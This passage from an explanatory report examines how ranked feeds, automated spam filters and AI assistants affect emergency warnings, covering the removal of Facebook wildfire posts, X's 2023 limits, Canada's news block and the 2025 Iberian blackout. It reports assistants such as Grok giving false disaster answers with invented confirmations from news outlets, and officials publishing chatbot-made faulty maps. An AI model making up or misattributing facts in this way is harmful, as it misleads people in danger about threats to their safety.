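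This makes the loop hard to stop. A driver who knows the rumour is false still has a good reason to fill up if everyone else is about to. An official who asks people not to panic also tells them that others may be panicking. The loop usually ends when most cars are full, because drivers then need little petrol for several days and deliveries can catch up.

Something similar happened in Britain in September 2021, after news outlets reported that BP was closing a small number of petrol stations because it lacked tanker drivers. Within days, long queues had formed across much of the country and many stations had run dry, although ministers and fuel companies said that refineries had plenty of fuel. The driver shortage was real, so the first reports weren't a false rumour, but the rush to buy made the disruption far worse.

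Those queues can't be blamed on ranked feeds alone. The story began in the national news, which reached millions of people who weren't looking at a feed. Relatives could pass on the warning in private messages, and anyone driving past a petrol station could see the queue. Ranking may have shown people more pictures of queues, including queues in distant towns, but we can't tell from the course of events alone how many extra drivers went to the pumps as a result.

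The blackout rumour of 2026 is a partial example. IBTimes UK cites a Bloomberg report that shoppers at the warehouse-store chain Costco bought emergency supplies as the posts spread. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said Americans didn't need to stockpile, according to PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026). The Costco report is evidence of extra buying, but not of empty shelves or a second wave of posts about them. Some shoppers may also have been responding to the real outages, or to television coverage of the outages and the rumour.

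The routes also affect each other. X's ranking gives a high weight to copying a post's link, so a rumour that people are likely to send to family groups can rank higher in the feed. A journalist may report a rumour because it is popular in the feed, and people then post the article. Someone with a chronological feed can still see a rumour if a friend finds it in a ranked feed and reposts it.

To estimate how much ranking contributes, a platform could record whether each view came from a followed account, a recommendation, a search or a link opened from a private message. It could then compare petrol sales in towns where it temporarily stopped recommending posts about a shortage with sales in similar towns where it didn't. Recommendations might account for most of a rumour's views but little of the extra buying, if the people who rushed to buy petrol had mostly heard from relatives or seen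 the queues themselves.

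## When ranking and automated moderation hold warnings back

An accurate warning from a neighbour may reach almost nobody, even while a rumour reaches millions. A platform's software may rank the warning low, demote it because it contains a link, remove it as spam, or show it only to people with an account. The person who posted it can detect some of these failures much more easily than others.

| What happens to the warning | What the poster sees | How the poster could find out |
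| --- | --- | --- |
| The software ranks it low | A normal post with few reactions | Hardly at all, since useful warnings often get few reactions anyway |
| The software demotes it for its link | The same | By posting it again without the link and comparing views |
| The software removes it as spam | A notice in place of the post | By looking at the page again, or when a reader asks where it went |
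| The platform shows it only to account holders | A normal post | By logging out and opening the page |

Most of the evidence concerns removal, because people can photograph a removal notice and send it to a journalist. Low ranking may well hold back more warnings, but people aren't notified when it happens.

### Facebook and the fires of 2024

At about 2 pm on Sunday 8 September 2024, smoke began rising from Clearlake, a town in Northern California. Lauri Hutchinson, a retired firefighter who lives across the lake, heard dispatchers on her husband's fire radio calling for evacuations. Within minutes she posted what she knew on the Facebook page of the Lake County Fire Safe Council, and kept adding updates. Then a retired sheriff's deputy asked why she had deleted the post. Facebook had removed it along with all the updates, and left a private note accusing her of trying to get likes, follows,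 shares or video views "in a misleading way".

The Washington Post's *Facebook is blocking emergency warnings as wildfires roar through West* (2024) collected more than 40 examples of Facebook removing emergency posts about Hurricane Debby in August and at least 20 fires since June. The posts came from volunteers, fire and sheriff's departments, news stations and disaster charities. Most contained links, including to Cal Fire, the US Forest Service and Watch Duty, a widely used wildfire alert app.

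Hutchinson said that Facebook had marked at least 12 of her posts as spam that year, and Chase Wink, who runs another fire page in the county, had lost about 30 in a month. When a fire broke out near Leadville, Colorado, in June, Facebook repeatedly deleted the Forest Service's daily updates and then suspended the page. Firefighters spent about a week testing ways to get around the filter.

The clearest example of delay came from Danilla Sands, a volunteer who runs a Facebook group with 37,000 members in neighbouring Mendocino County. On 3 September a fire started beneath an overpass in Ukiah and spread along both sides of the freeway. Sands posted a summary and kept listening to the emergency radio. About 30 minutes later, frightened residents began asking her which neighbourhoods were in danger, and some said the county's own alerts weren't working well. She checked the group and found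 her post was gone. Her replacement post stayed up, but by then 35 minutes had passed.

The first post was probably visible for part of that time, so the group may have been without a warning for less than 35 minutes. A much shorter gap could still matter. In Clearlake, firefighters were evacuating hundreds of people, including everyone in a Walmart, less than 20 minutes after the fire began.

Facebook didn't alert people when their posts disappeared from public view. Hutchinson and Sands both found out because readers contacted them, which is less likely to happen to someone with a small audience. A resident who believes a warning is still up has no reason to repeat it or ring the neighbours.

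The removals also discouraged people from posting, and counts of removed posts don't include the warnings they decided not to write. Angela Oakley, a manager at the American Red Cross who lost several posts during Hurricane Debby, said she had "stopped sharing valuable information" during emergencies because she was afraid of losing her page. Her fear was reasonable, since Facebook had suspended the accounts of two people with too many spam warnings. Oakley and about ten others had repeatedly contested Facebook's decisions and said they never got a reply.

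The investigation can't show how common the removals were. The Washington Post relied on interviews and messages with nearly 20 people, many of whom had lost posts, and it didn't know how many emergency posts Facebook had left up. But the examples came from different states, fires and kinds of organisation, so one overactive local page can't explain them.

### What Meta fixed

Facebook's spokesperson, Erin McPike, told the newspaper that the company was "investigating this issue and working quickly to address it". Meta, which owns Facebook, doesn't appear to have since explained what went wrong or what it changed. The AI Incident Database's public record of the case, *Incident 796*, lists three news reports and no response from the company.

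Similar removals had happened in March 2020, when Facebook wrongly marked posts about the coronavirus and many other topics as spam. According to Reuters' *Facebook Bug Causes Legitimate Coronavirus Posts to Be Marked as Spam*, Guy Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, blamed an automated system that removes links to abusive websites. He said Facebook had restored all the posts.

The removals also seem to have continued after September 2024. As Hurricane Helene approached later that month, Grice Connect, a local news site in Georgia, reported that social media platforms had removed its story about a county map of road conditions. The platforms had also removed other harmless posts in the previous weeks, including one about a diner closing. Grice Connect didn't name the platforms, so its report doesn't prove that Facebook's fault persisted.

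In January 2025 Meta announced that it would use automated removal more sparingly. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Halving the removals probably spared some genuine warnings, though part of the fall could be due to less spam. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025, but it doesn't say what kinds of post the bug affected.

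No similar series of removed fire warnings seems to have been reported in 2025 or 2026. This is only moderately reassuring, because the 2024 removals had gone on for about three months before a national newspaper connected them.

Similar mistakes continued outside emergencies. In June 2026 Facebook disabled the account of Joel Glaser, who heads an association of Minnesota radio stations, for supposed child sexual exploitation. Glaser told FOX 9, in *Facebook bans Minnesota radio exec after AI flags news posts*, that he thought the software had confused a missing-child alert he shared with a post about a Holocaust survivor. Meta hasn't confirmed his guess. In November Facebook removed two posts linking to news of software releases and cited its cybersecurity rules, according to FOSS Force's *Zuck's Minions Ban Me From Posting to Facebook* (2026). The same links stayed up on Bluesky, Mastodon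 and X.

Meta is automating more of its moderation. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. Meta said the models make 13% fewer errors than people, but some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight. A lower average error rate would help, but the rate could still be higher for unusual events such as fires.

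Appeals are unlikely to restore an urgent post in time. Glaser was promised a review and received a rejection one minute later. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews the company's decisions, found systematic unfairness in how Meta disables accounts. During Brazil's 2026 election, Meta told a court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Even that exceptional deadline would be too long for a warning that is useful for only 20 minutes.

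### Why a fire looks like spam

Spam filters rely partly on how people post, because spammers can easily change their wording. Meta's *Spam* policy prohibits posting or sharing "at very high frequencies", whether a person or a program does it. Meta may also restrict accounts that post less often if they show other signs of spam, such as repetitive content. The rule makes sense for someone advertising fake sunglasses in 200 groups, but a volunteer who posts the same evacuation map in every group in the county and then updates it every ten minutes behaves in much the same way.

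Facebook has described ordinary sharing as spam under this rule. KQED's *Facebook's Group Admins at Their Wits' End Over Content Moderation* reports that when the administrator of several history groups complained about restrictions, a Facebook spokesperson said that uploading the same posts to multiple groups at "high frequency" qualifies as spam.

Moderation can also flag a new page because it suddenly attracts a large audience. In July 2024 the team fighting the Lone Rock Fire in Oregon lost the use of its Facebook page, and Facebook removed one of its video updates as spam. According to *Facebook Page Temporarily Not Functional due to Facebook Review 07-20-2024* (2024), a notice on the federal fire information site InciWeb, Facebook had flagged the page's "newness and engagement level". Any page for a particular fire has to be new, and if it is useful, thousands of people will visit it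 within days.

Automated moderation can also suspend large accounts during bursts of activity. On 17 October 2026, during a national day of protest in the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the organisers, the No Kings coalition, for about 90 minutes. Wallace reports that a Meta executive first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, the executive said that Meta's security systems had wrongly suspended the account after detecting an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. Under either explanation, the software mistook a surge of activity for abuse. A large wildfire produces surges both in what people post and share and in what AI tools read.

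A filter may also remove a post because of the website it links to rather than the post's own content. If it mistakenly classifies Watch Duty's site as abusive, it can remove every post that links there. Suppose five neighbours each post a warning and the filter has a 5% chance of wrongly removing each post. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 3 million. If all five posts use the same link and the filter checks only the link, the chance is 5%.

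Meta hasn't said which of these signals caused the removals in 2024. A link error is plausible because many of the removed posts had links, and a system that checked links had a fault in 2020. But that wouldn't explain why Facebook also removed posts with screenshots from Watch Duty.

### How a filter can be right on average and wrong about a fire

About 91% of Facebook's removals were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In late 2025 the company reported that wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram. Neither figure measures the filter's performance on posts about an emergency, which depends partly on how many of those posts are spam.

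Suppose 1% of a million ordinary posts are spam, and a filter catches 90% of the spam and wrongly removes 0.09% of the genuine posts. These rates are invented but roughly match Meta's averages, which cover all its rules, not just spam. Now suppose residents and agencies write 10,000 posts about a wildfire, and only 10 are spam, such as fake appeals for donations. The last column raises the wrongful removal rate to 5% to account for bursts and repeated links.

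| | Ordinary posts | Fire posts, same error rates | Fire posts that resemble spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total posts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Spam posts | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Spam removed | 9,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Genuine posts removed | 891 | 9 | 500 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 91% | 50% | 2% |

In the middle column, the filter is as good as before, but half its removals are wrong because there is so little spam to find. In the last column, 98% of the removals are wrong. Facebook and Instagram carry hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, so 500 more mistakes would not visibly change Meta's average.

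People who post the most updates are the most likely to lose at least one. If errors are independent, a volunteer who writes 30 updates has about a 3% chance of losing at least one at an error rate of 0.09%, and about a 79% chance at an error rate of 5%. This fits the complaints in Lake County, where the people who ran fire pages repeatedly lost posts.

Turning the filter off for posts about the fire would save about 500 genuine posts and let only nine more spam posts through, but spammers would soon learn to mention the fire. A platform could limit the exemption to established local accounts, though that would exclude new pages like the one for the Lone Rock Fire.

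### X's limits on posting and reading in 2023

In spring 2023 Twitter began to restrict and charge for its API, which lets other software post and read automatically. Many public agencies used it to publish warnings. US National Weather Service offices said they might no longer be able to post every warning automatically, and New York's public transport authority stopped posting service alerts on the site in late April.

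On 2 May Twitter said that verified government and publicly owned services could use the API free of charge for weather alerts, transport updates and emergency notifications. The New York authority returned within days. The exemption solved much of the problem for official alerts, but it didn't cover volunteers. The access they needed cost at least US$42,000 a month, according to *From blue bird to black swan* (Putric, 2023). After the earthquake in Turkey and Syria that February, more than 22,000 volunteers had used free access to map survivors' calls for help and had passed the map to rescue crews.

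That summer the site also limited verified accounts to reading 6,000 posts a day and other accounts to 600. The limits made it harder for agencies to receive warnings from residents. Putric reports that a fire district in Spokane County, Washington, reached its limit in ten minutes during the wildfire season and couldn't see posts about the fires for the next 14 hours. British Columbia's transport ministry reached its limit on a weekend when it was sharing information about wildfire evacuations.

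If the fire district's account was unverified, it loaded about one post a second. That would be fast for a person, but a screen following several searches at once could easily reach that rate, and following several searches is a sensible way to watch a fire. A limit meant to stop automated copying of the site could therefore affect an emergency office much sooner than a casual reader.

For a while, people without an account couldn't read Twitter posts at all. Government Technology's *Social Media Changes Are Impacting Government Messaging* reports that the site introduced this block quietly and later lifted it just as quietly. Mike Allende, who manages online engagement for Washington State's transport department, said that emergency information is a public service and that people shouldn't have to join a particular platform to get it. The block cut off many potential readers, since only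 about 22% of US adults used Twitter in 2022, according to Scientific American's *Twitter Chaos Endangers Public Safety, Emergency Managers Warn*. Some people who didn't use Twitter could still receive screenshots.

Lifting the block on logged-out visitors didn't fully restore their access, because they then saw an account's most-liked posts first instead of its newest. An agency could check for either problem by logging out and viewing its own page, but staff would normally be logged in and see nothing wrong.

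The site had also begun to rank replies from paying subscribers higher, and Allende said that hostile comments from some of them were crowding out people with real concerns about traffic or weather. The department's staff might have more trouble finding a driver's reply about a fallen tree.

### Canada's news block

Meta blocks news in Canada as a deliberate policy, not because of a filtering error. Canada's Online News Act requires large platforms to pay news organisations for carrying their work. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram for everyone in the country, starting on 1 August 2023. Canadians could no longer see posts by news outlets or share links to their articles.

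Two weeks later, wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife, a northern city of about 20,000 people, and of parts of Kelowna in British Columbia. Residents couldn't share a local outlet's article about which road was open, so some posted screenshots or copied the text. The government called on Meta to lift the block for the emergency. Meta refused and said people could still get information from official agencies and use Facebook's Safety Check to tell others they were safe.

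Meta's answer had some merit, because the block didn't apply to governments, fire services or residents' own words. But local reporters often combine announcements from several agencies and explain what they mean for a particular town. Screenshots also remove the link to the latest version, a serious loss when evacuation routes change during the day.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that after a year news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. That figure measures attention to news in general, and nobody seems to have measured whether anyone evacuated late from a fire as a result. The block was still in force in August 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney said his government was considering whether to repeal the law.

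### Do platforms demote outside links?

Many people who post for a living believe that platforms show a post to fewer people if it links to another site, and Marx used the same idea to explain the comments on flood warnings in New South Wales. Platforms have a motive to do this, since a reader who follows a link stops seeing their advertisements. But posts with links could also reach fewer people without any rule against them.

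Statements from X support the claim that links lose reach. In 2023 Elon Musk said that X's algorithm tries to maximise the time people spend on the site, so links get less attention. In October 2025 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, gave a different explanation. He said that when someone opened a link, the web page covered the post, so people forgot to like it or reply, and X got no clear signal that the post was good.

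The weights that X published in August 2026 fit Bier's explanation better than a direct penalty. Opening a link adds to a post's score, with a weight of 0.2, and the main published weights include no deduction for containing one. Suppose the resident adds a river gauge link to the car park warning, which scored 0.32. If 10% of readers open the link, and all the other reactions halve because those readers don't come back, the score falls by 44%, to 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18.

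The reaction figures are invented, and X may run different code from the published version, so a separate penalty is still possible. The delay for the driver with a car by the river is the same whatever its cause.

The evidence about Facebook is weaker. Meta reports that links to the 20 most widely viewed websites together accounted for about 0.3% of views in the main feed in late 2025. The share could be this low even if Facebook doesn't demote links, because most people may post family photographs and videos instead.

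Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* describes demoting (reducing the reach of) posts from people or pages that artificially boost their views, for example by coordinating to share the same content at high rates across many seemingly separate pages. The software might misclassify neighbouring towns' reposts of the sheriff's evacuation map as this kind of coordination, though the rule isn't aimed at them. The people who posted the map would probably never know, because a demotion, unlike a spam removal, would leave every copy in place.

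### Food shortages in Shanghai

In April 2022 the authorities in Shanghai confined most of the city's 25 million residents to their homes to stop an outbreak of Covid-19. Many people ran short of food because shops had closed, few delivery drivers could work, and government supplies arrived late or unevenly. Residents used social media to ask for food and describe conditions in their buildings, and Chinese platforms removed many of these posts.

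The best-known case was *Voices of April*, a six-minute video that played recordings of residents and officials over aerial pictures of the city. In some, people pleaded for food or medical help. Platforms began removing the video on 22 April, soon after it spread. People then posted copies that were upside down, placed inside other videos or otherwise altered, and the platforms removed many of those too.

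Accidental low ranking differs from the removal of posts in Shanghai because the ranking software isn't set to suppress the subject. A resident whose flood warning ranks low can try again with a photograph, and a friend can find the original by searching for it. If many people react, the warning rises. In Shanghai, wide attention made removal more likely, and the platforms tried to remove new versions of the same material. Anyone who searched for posts about hunger would have found fewer than people had written, so households that had run out of food had a harder time learning how many others had too.

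Meta's news block in Canada was also deliberate, but Meta announced it in advance and applied it to news outlets regardless of what they reported. Canadians knew, or could find out, that they had to look elsewhere for news, whereas censoring reports of a shortage works best when people don't know that reports are missing.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a removal was deliberate. It helps to check whether unrelated posts disappeared at the same time. Facebook's 2020 fault removed posts on all topics, and Grice Connect lost its item about a diner as well as its storm map, so an accident is the more likely explanation in both cases. Errors that consistently affect one side are more suspicious. In Brazil, the electoral prosecutor's office argued that Meta's errors varied by presidential candidate, which weakened the company's claim that they were technical. Meta denied treating the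 candidates unequally.

Users can also deliberately trigger an automatic filter to get someone else's posts removed. In July 2024 Facebook removed scores of posts by In-Depth Solomons, a newsroom in Solomon Islands, for several hours as spam. Meta called it a "technical error", but an expert quoted by OCCRP (2024), an international network of investigative journalists, thought users had probably reported the posts as spam. If so, a few people who wanted to hide a chemical leak or an empty fuel depot could do the same to a local page, and its owner would receive the same notice that Hutchinson did.

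## Whether assistants and feeds leave independent ways to notice an outage

People at home in a power cut can see that their lights are off, but they depend on others to learn how far it extends, what caused it and how long it will last. A blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and Spain's public polling institute, CIS, questioned 1,752 people over the next two days. Its *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025) reports that 60% thought the government had given too little information. Of those, 38% mainly wanted to know more about the cause and 26% about when the power would return.

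People elsewhere can't even check whether the lights are on. The man at work could ring his father on Mill Lane, but a landline that runs through a broadband router stops working when the router loses power, so an unanswered call might mean a power cut or only that his father is asleep.

He could also try an assistant, a feed, the council's page and a local news site, and think he had made four independent checks even if all four depended on the same report or the same mobile mast.

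### Where the channels meet

An assistant can take its answer from social media posts. Grok searches posts on X as well as web pages, and it often replies in public, so its answers become posts that others read and share. Its false claim that Hawaii's tsunami warning had been cancelled circulated this way. Someone who had already seen such a claim in the feed could easily mistake Grok's answer for confirmation.

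People also use AI to make false warnings. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a run of viral videos with made-up severe weather alerts, each aimed at a single US state. An assistant that finds such material may repeat it, as ChatGPT apparently did with the Malibu earthquake that never happened. A fake alert for one town would be about as easy to make as one for a whole state, and fewer people would be able to correct it.

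Officials use chatbots too, which is more worrying because people check rumours against official messages. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made with a chatbot, of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, had heard about the graphic from a meteorologist. She told Grist that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in the county and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". Grist doesn't report whether anyone acted on the graphic.

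A resident who doubted the graphic and asked an assistant could have got an answer based on that same graphic, with the county cited as the source. Most emergency agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but Sarah Miller, who trains emergency managers, told Grist that people use it unofficially, through personal or free accounts. When they do, the public can't tell which official messages came partly from a chatbot.

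Two other official maps had similar errors. In January 2026, the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast that included the Idaho towns of "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’* reports that neither town exists and that the agency confirmed the office had used AI to make the base map. In May, DeKalb County in Georgia sent out a map of suspected arson attacks with roads in the wrong places. Two experts told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that AI may have produced it (*Is it AI?*, 2026). The county didn't confirm this, and its fire chief thought someone had taken the image from Google.

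Neither map was likely to hurt anyone. The Weather Service deleted its post the day The Washington Post asked about it, and DeKalb's mapping staff drew a new map after The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked about the oddities. In all three cases, someone outside the agency knew the place or the weather well enough to see that the picture was wrong.

### Bondi Beach and asking a second assistant

On 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A video showed a bystander, Ahmed Al Ahmed, wrestling a rifle from one of them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* reports that when people on X asked about the footage, Grok identified him as Guy Gilboa-Dalal, an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage. Grok added that his family, the Times of Israel and CNN had confirmed this. Elsewhere it said the footage showed a cyclone at Currumbin Beach, which is in another state,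 and named the bystander as "Edward Crabtree". It later posted a correction, which it attributed to a re-evaluation.

A person who saw the video, asked Grok about it and noticed the names of two news organisations might have counted four sources, when there were only one video and one wrong answer. The wrong names probably did not endanger anyone nearby, but the cyclone answer could have, because someone in Bondi who asked whether the video was real might have concluded that there had been no shooting.

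Asking a different assistant is an obvious check, and the differences between assistants in the audits suggest that it often helps, but not always. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google AI* page, Perplexity and Grok both reportedly gave false answers after the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. These included claims that Kirk was alive, that real footage was satire, and that an innocent man was the suspect. Google's AI summary reportedly made a different false claim, about a Ukrainian list of enemies. The entry rests on one report and doesn't separate Perplexity's errors from Grok's, so it's weak evidence of how often two assistants make the same mistake.

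### The chance that every channel misses

Engineers have studied this problem in machines with backup parts, where a common-cause failure is one fault that disables several channels counted as separate. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, points out that such failures can defeat the purpose of having backups.

Suppose a person has *n* channels, and each has a chance *q* of missing an outage. Let *b* be the share of those misses that have a common cause. The chance that all *n* channels miss the outage is roughly

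*M* = *b* × *q* + ((1 − *b*) × *q*)^*n*

The first part covers faults that affect every channel at once. The second covers separate faults that happen to coincide.

If three channels each miss 100 of 1,000 local outages (*q* = 0.1) and their misses are independent, about one outage will be missed by all three. If a fifth of each channel's misses instead come from a cause that affects all three (*b* = 0.2), they will all miss the same 20 outages, plus an average of about 0.5 more through separate faults that coincide. The chance that all three miss an outage rises from 0.001 to about 0.02, although no channel has become less reliable.

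| Share of misses with a common cause | 2 channels | 3 channels | 6 channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

With *b* at 0.2, going from three linked channels to six barely changes the chance of hearing nothing. Adding one independent channel helps much more, even if it's unreliable. A neighbour who notices only half of all outages, but whose misses are unrelated to those of the other three channels, would cut that chance from about 2% to 1%.

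Nobody has measured *b* for assistants and feeds. They often rely on the same reports and mobile networks, so 0.2 may be too low. *b* probably also changes during an event. At 18:50 on Mill Lane, every channel that relies on a published notice misses the fault for the same reason. By 20:00 there are several reports, and one channel's miss is less likely to affect the others.

The formula also treats every channel as equally reliable and every common fault as disabling all of them, while many real faults would disable only two or three. It counts only misses, so it doesn't cover several channels repeating the same false report. To estimate *b*, researchers could take a sample of real outages, record when each channel first reported them, and count how often every channel was late.

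### What still worked in the Iberian blackout

The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a severe test because one fault cut the electricity that nearly every channel needs. It began at 12:33 Spanish time and was the worst on the European power system in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. *SPARC* (2026) reports that the grid returned after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

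Home internet connections failed first because routers had no power. People switched to their phones, which put a heavy load on mobile masts just as many were running down their batteries. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from a very large sample of phones in Portugal. The share of users with no service rose from under 0.1% to more than 10% within two hours, and passed one in three that evening. That share varied greatly between mobile companies.

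| Portuguese mobile operator | Highest share of subscribers without service |
| --- | --- |
| MEO | Just over 16% |
| NOS | Nearly 30% |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% |
| DIGI | More than 90% |

Kehoe attributes much of the difference to how many masts had backup power and how long it lasted. DIGI's network also stayed down for more than a day, which suggests a failure in its central equipment. A household with one phone on MEO and another on DIGI therefore had a much better chance of keeping a signal than a household with two phones on DIGI. But NOS and Vodafone share many rural masts, so having one phone on each was a less independent backup in rural areas than having phones on two fully separate networks.

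In Spain, about 12% of users on the worst-hit network had no service after two hours, according to the industry body GSMA. In *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, Beck Peccoz (2025) told a meeting of network engineers that mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. Operators differed too much for that to have been true everywhere. But the GSMA figure may understate the problem, since a phone can have a signal and still be unable to load a feed because the network is overloaded.

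The assistants and feeds probably kept running. Hohlfeld found in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic at four large internet exchanges, where networks pass data to each other, fell by 33–70% within minutes but settled at about its usual overnight level. The central equipment had backup power, but most of the people trying to reach it did not. Xataka On's *While Spain and Portugal Went Dark, Starlink Kept Users Online* reports that users of Starlink, the satellite internet service, stayed online if they could power their equipment.

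Sites with separate backup generators could still have failed together if they relied on the same fuel deliveries. Hours into the blackout, diesel generators began to fail at a large data centre, and Hohlfeld found that this disrupted global internet routing more than the original power failure had. *SPARC* notes that the industry standard requires data centres to store 12 hours of fuel, which is less time than Spain's grid took to recover. Beck Peccoz adds that petrol stations were closed and roads were jammed, so tankers couldn't refill generators.

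### Battery radio

Radio did best among the channels that could tell people about more than their own street. CIS found that 50% of people in mainland Spain already had a battery radio at home and another 3% bought or borrowed one that day. Since 62% heard the radio at some point during the blackout, some people without a battery radio must have used car radios or listened with others. Among listeners, 89% rated the information good or very good. Cridland's *Emergency radio listening* cites Spanish audience research that found one in four people over 14 listening between 18:00 and 18:30.

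Only 42% of radio listeners, or about 26% of all adults, heard the radio within an hour of the power failing. Another 36% of listeners took more than two hours. Some may have waited because they expected their phones to recover, but others may have had no radio within reach, since more than half of the people surveyed weren't at home when the power failed.

Radio stations also depend on electricity and telephones, and battery sets would have been useless if the transmitters had lost power too. RTVE's *Mantener la emisión y no especular en un estudio a oscuras* (2026) is a presenter's account of the day at Spain's public radio network, which broadcast a special programme for more than eight hours from a studio with its computers off. The station took listeners' calls for as long as the phones worked. Euronews (2025) said its reporters sent videos and eyewitness accounts before many of them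 went silent. Beck Peccoz lists regional television and radio among the services that failed as the hours passed.

The presenter also wanted to avoid speculating, and nobody could have given listeners a reliable cause that afternoon. The final report of ENTSO-E's expert panel came out on 20 March 2026, almost 11 months later, and attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including grid oscillations, poor voltage control and power stations disconnecting one after another. By then many people had settled on other explanations. In the CIS survey, 27% already thought somebody had caused the blackout deliberately, for example with a cyberattack. Monzón (2025) reports a later survey in which 70% of Spaniards believed at least one false story about the cause. A coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation commissioned that survey, and the figure depends heavily on how many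 stories the survey included.

Amateur radio operators provided one of the earliest signs of recovery. They need electricity to transmit but not necessarily the internet, and Hohlfeld found that some were back on the air before his network measurements showed a wider recovery. Few households could use that signal, but it is a good example of a channel that can work when internet-based ones fail.

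In June 2026, Spain's government announced that operators would have to guarantee four hours of mobile coverage in a blackout (Moreira, 2026, *El Gobierno anuncia un nuevo derecho en caso de apagón*). The targets are to cover half the population in the first year and three-quarters by the third (Dans, 2026, *El día en que descubrimos que el móvil también se apagaba*). In the April 2025 blackout, four hours of coverage would have lasted until about 16:30, with most of the blackout still to come in many places.

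The most useful backup depends on the size of the outage.

| Channel | Power cut on Mill Lane | Iberian blackout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking outside | Shows that the street is dark | Shows that the street is dark, but not that the whole country is |
| Asking neighbours | Gives a good idea of the area affected | Adds little, unless a neighbour has a radio |
| Assistant or feed | Works, but may have nothing to report yet | Worked until the phone lost service |
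| Battery radio | Unlikely to mention forty houses | Kept reporting, where transmitters had power |

### Do the new channels add to the old ones or replace them?

If people keep their other channels, an assistant or a feed can only improve their chance of hearing about an outage. These tools also reach people whom older channels miss. The man at work across town wouldn't hear a siren on Mill Lane or a knock on his father's door. A tourist who doesn't know which local station to listen to, or doesn't speak the language, can ask an assistant in their own. Residents' posts can reveal an earthquake or a large power cut within minutes. Beaty, who is mainly concerned about AI misinformation in emergencies, agrees that posts have helped rescuers find stranded people and map damage.

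The case against is that people may not keep the other channels, or the channels may not survive. A local newspaper earns money from readers who visit its site or subscribe. When an assistant summarises the paper's report of a power cut, most readers probably don't click through. If the paper then cuts its evening reporter, nobody writes the 19:40 article about Mill Lane, and the assistant loses a source too. The man at work would have two fewer ways to find out about the outage, and he might not notice until he needed them. There would also be fewer journalists to ask why a county's map has roads in the wrong places.

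Assistants can't be responsible for most of the decline in local news so far. Local papers lost advertising to websites for many years before chatbots existed, and few people use chatbots for news even now. Feeds have had longer to do damage, but they also send readers to local papers. Meta's news block in Canada showed how much attention a feed can send to news outlets, and how quickly a company can take it away.

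Volunteers who build a warning service inside a feed take a similar risk. The Facebook group in Mendocino County can reach far more people than a phone tree could, but only while Facebook leaves the warnings up. Whether the group makes the county better off depends largely on residents still having phone alerts, sirens and radios the next time a post disappears.

### Have people given up other channels?

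The available surveys suggest that so far people have mostly added new channels to the ones they already used. In Pew's December 2025 survey, online groups had grown as a source of local news since 2018, but word of mouth and local television were still more common. The evidence that people have changed where they look first is stronger, since far fewer Americans now start with a news organisation when news breaks.

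Pew asked only about news, though, and someone who gets local news from television every evening can't do so in a power cut. The Spanish survey is more relevant because it asked what people had and used in a real emergency. Half had a battery radio, even though nearly everyone in Spain has a mobile phone, and about 6% of all respondents said, without prompting, that they had missed having one at home. But CIS asked only once, so the survey can't show whether radio ownership is rising or falling, and it didn't ask whether people had tried an assistant or a feed first.

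People can also lose a channel without deciding to give it up. Cridland points out that Australia's emergency broadcaster, the ABC, is on AM radio in most capital cities, and that fewer and fewer homes have a battery-powered AM receiver. The ABC would still be broadcasting in a blackout, but fewer people would be able to hear it.

Young adults seem to have the least variety in where they look first. In Pew's survey, 74% of Americans aged 18 to 29 turned first to a search engine, social media or a chatbot when news broke, compared with about 21% of those aged 65 and over. All three need an internet connection, and during a power cut people usually reach them through the same phone and mobile network. Many young adults may have a car radio or a neighbour they could ask, but they would have to think of these after their usual source had stopped working.

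## What providers, agencies and regulators can change

An assistant that answers only from its training data has no information about tonight's fire, so the simplest remedy is to search the web whenever somebody asks about a possible emergency. In the Stanford audit, assistants were much less accurate with search switched off. To catch questions that don't mention a time, the software could search whenever a question combines a place with a word such as smoke, siren, flood, power or petrol. Some of these searches would be unnecessary, and each would cost a little money and delay the answer by a few seconds.

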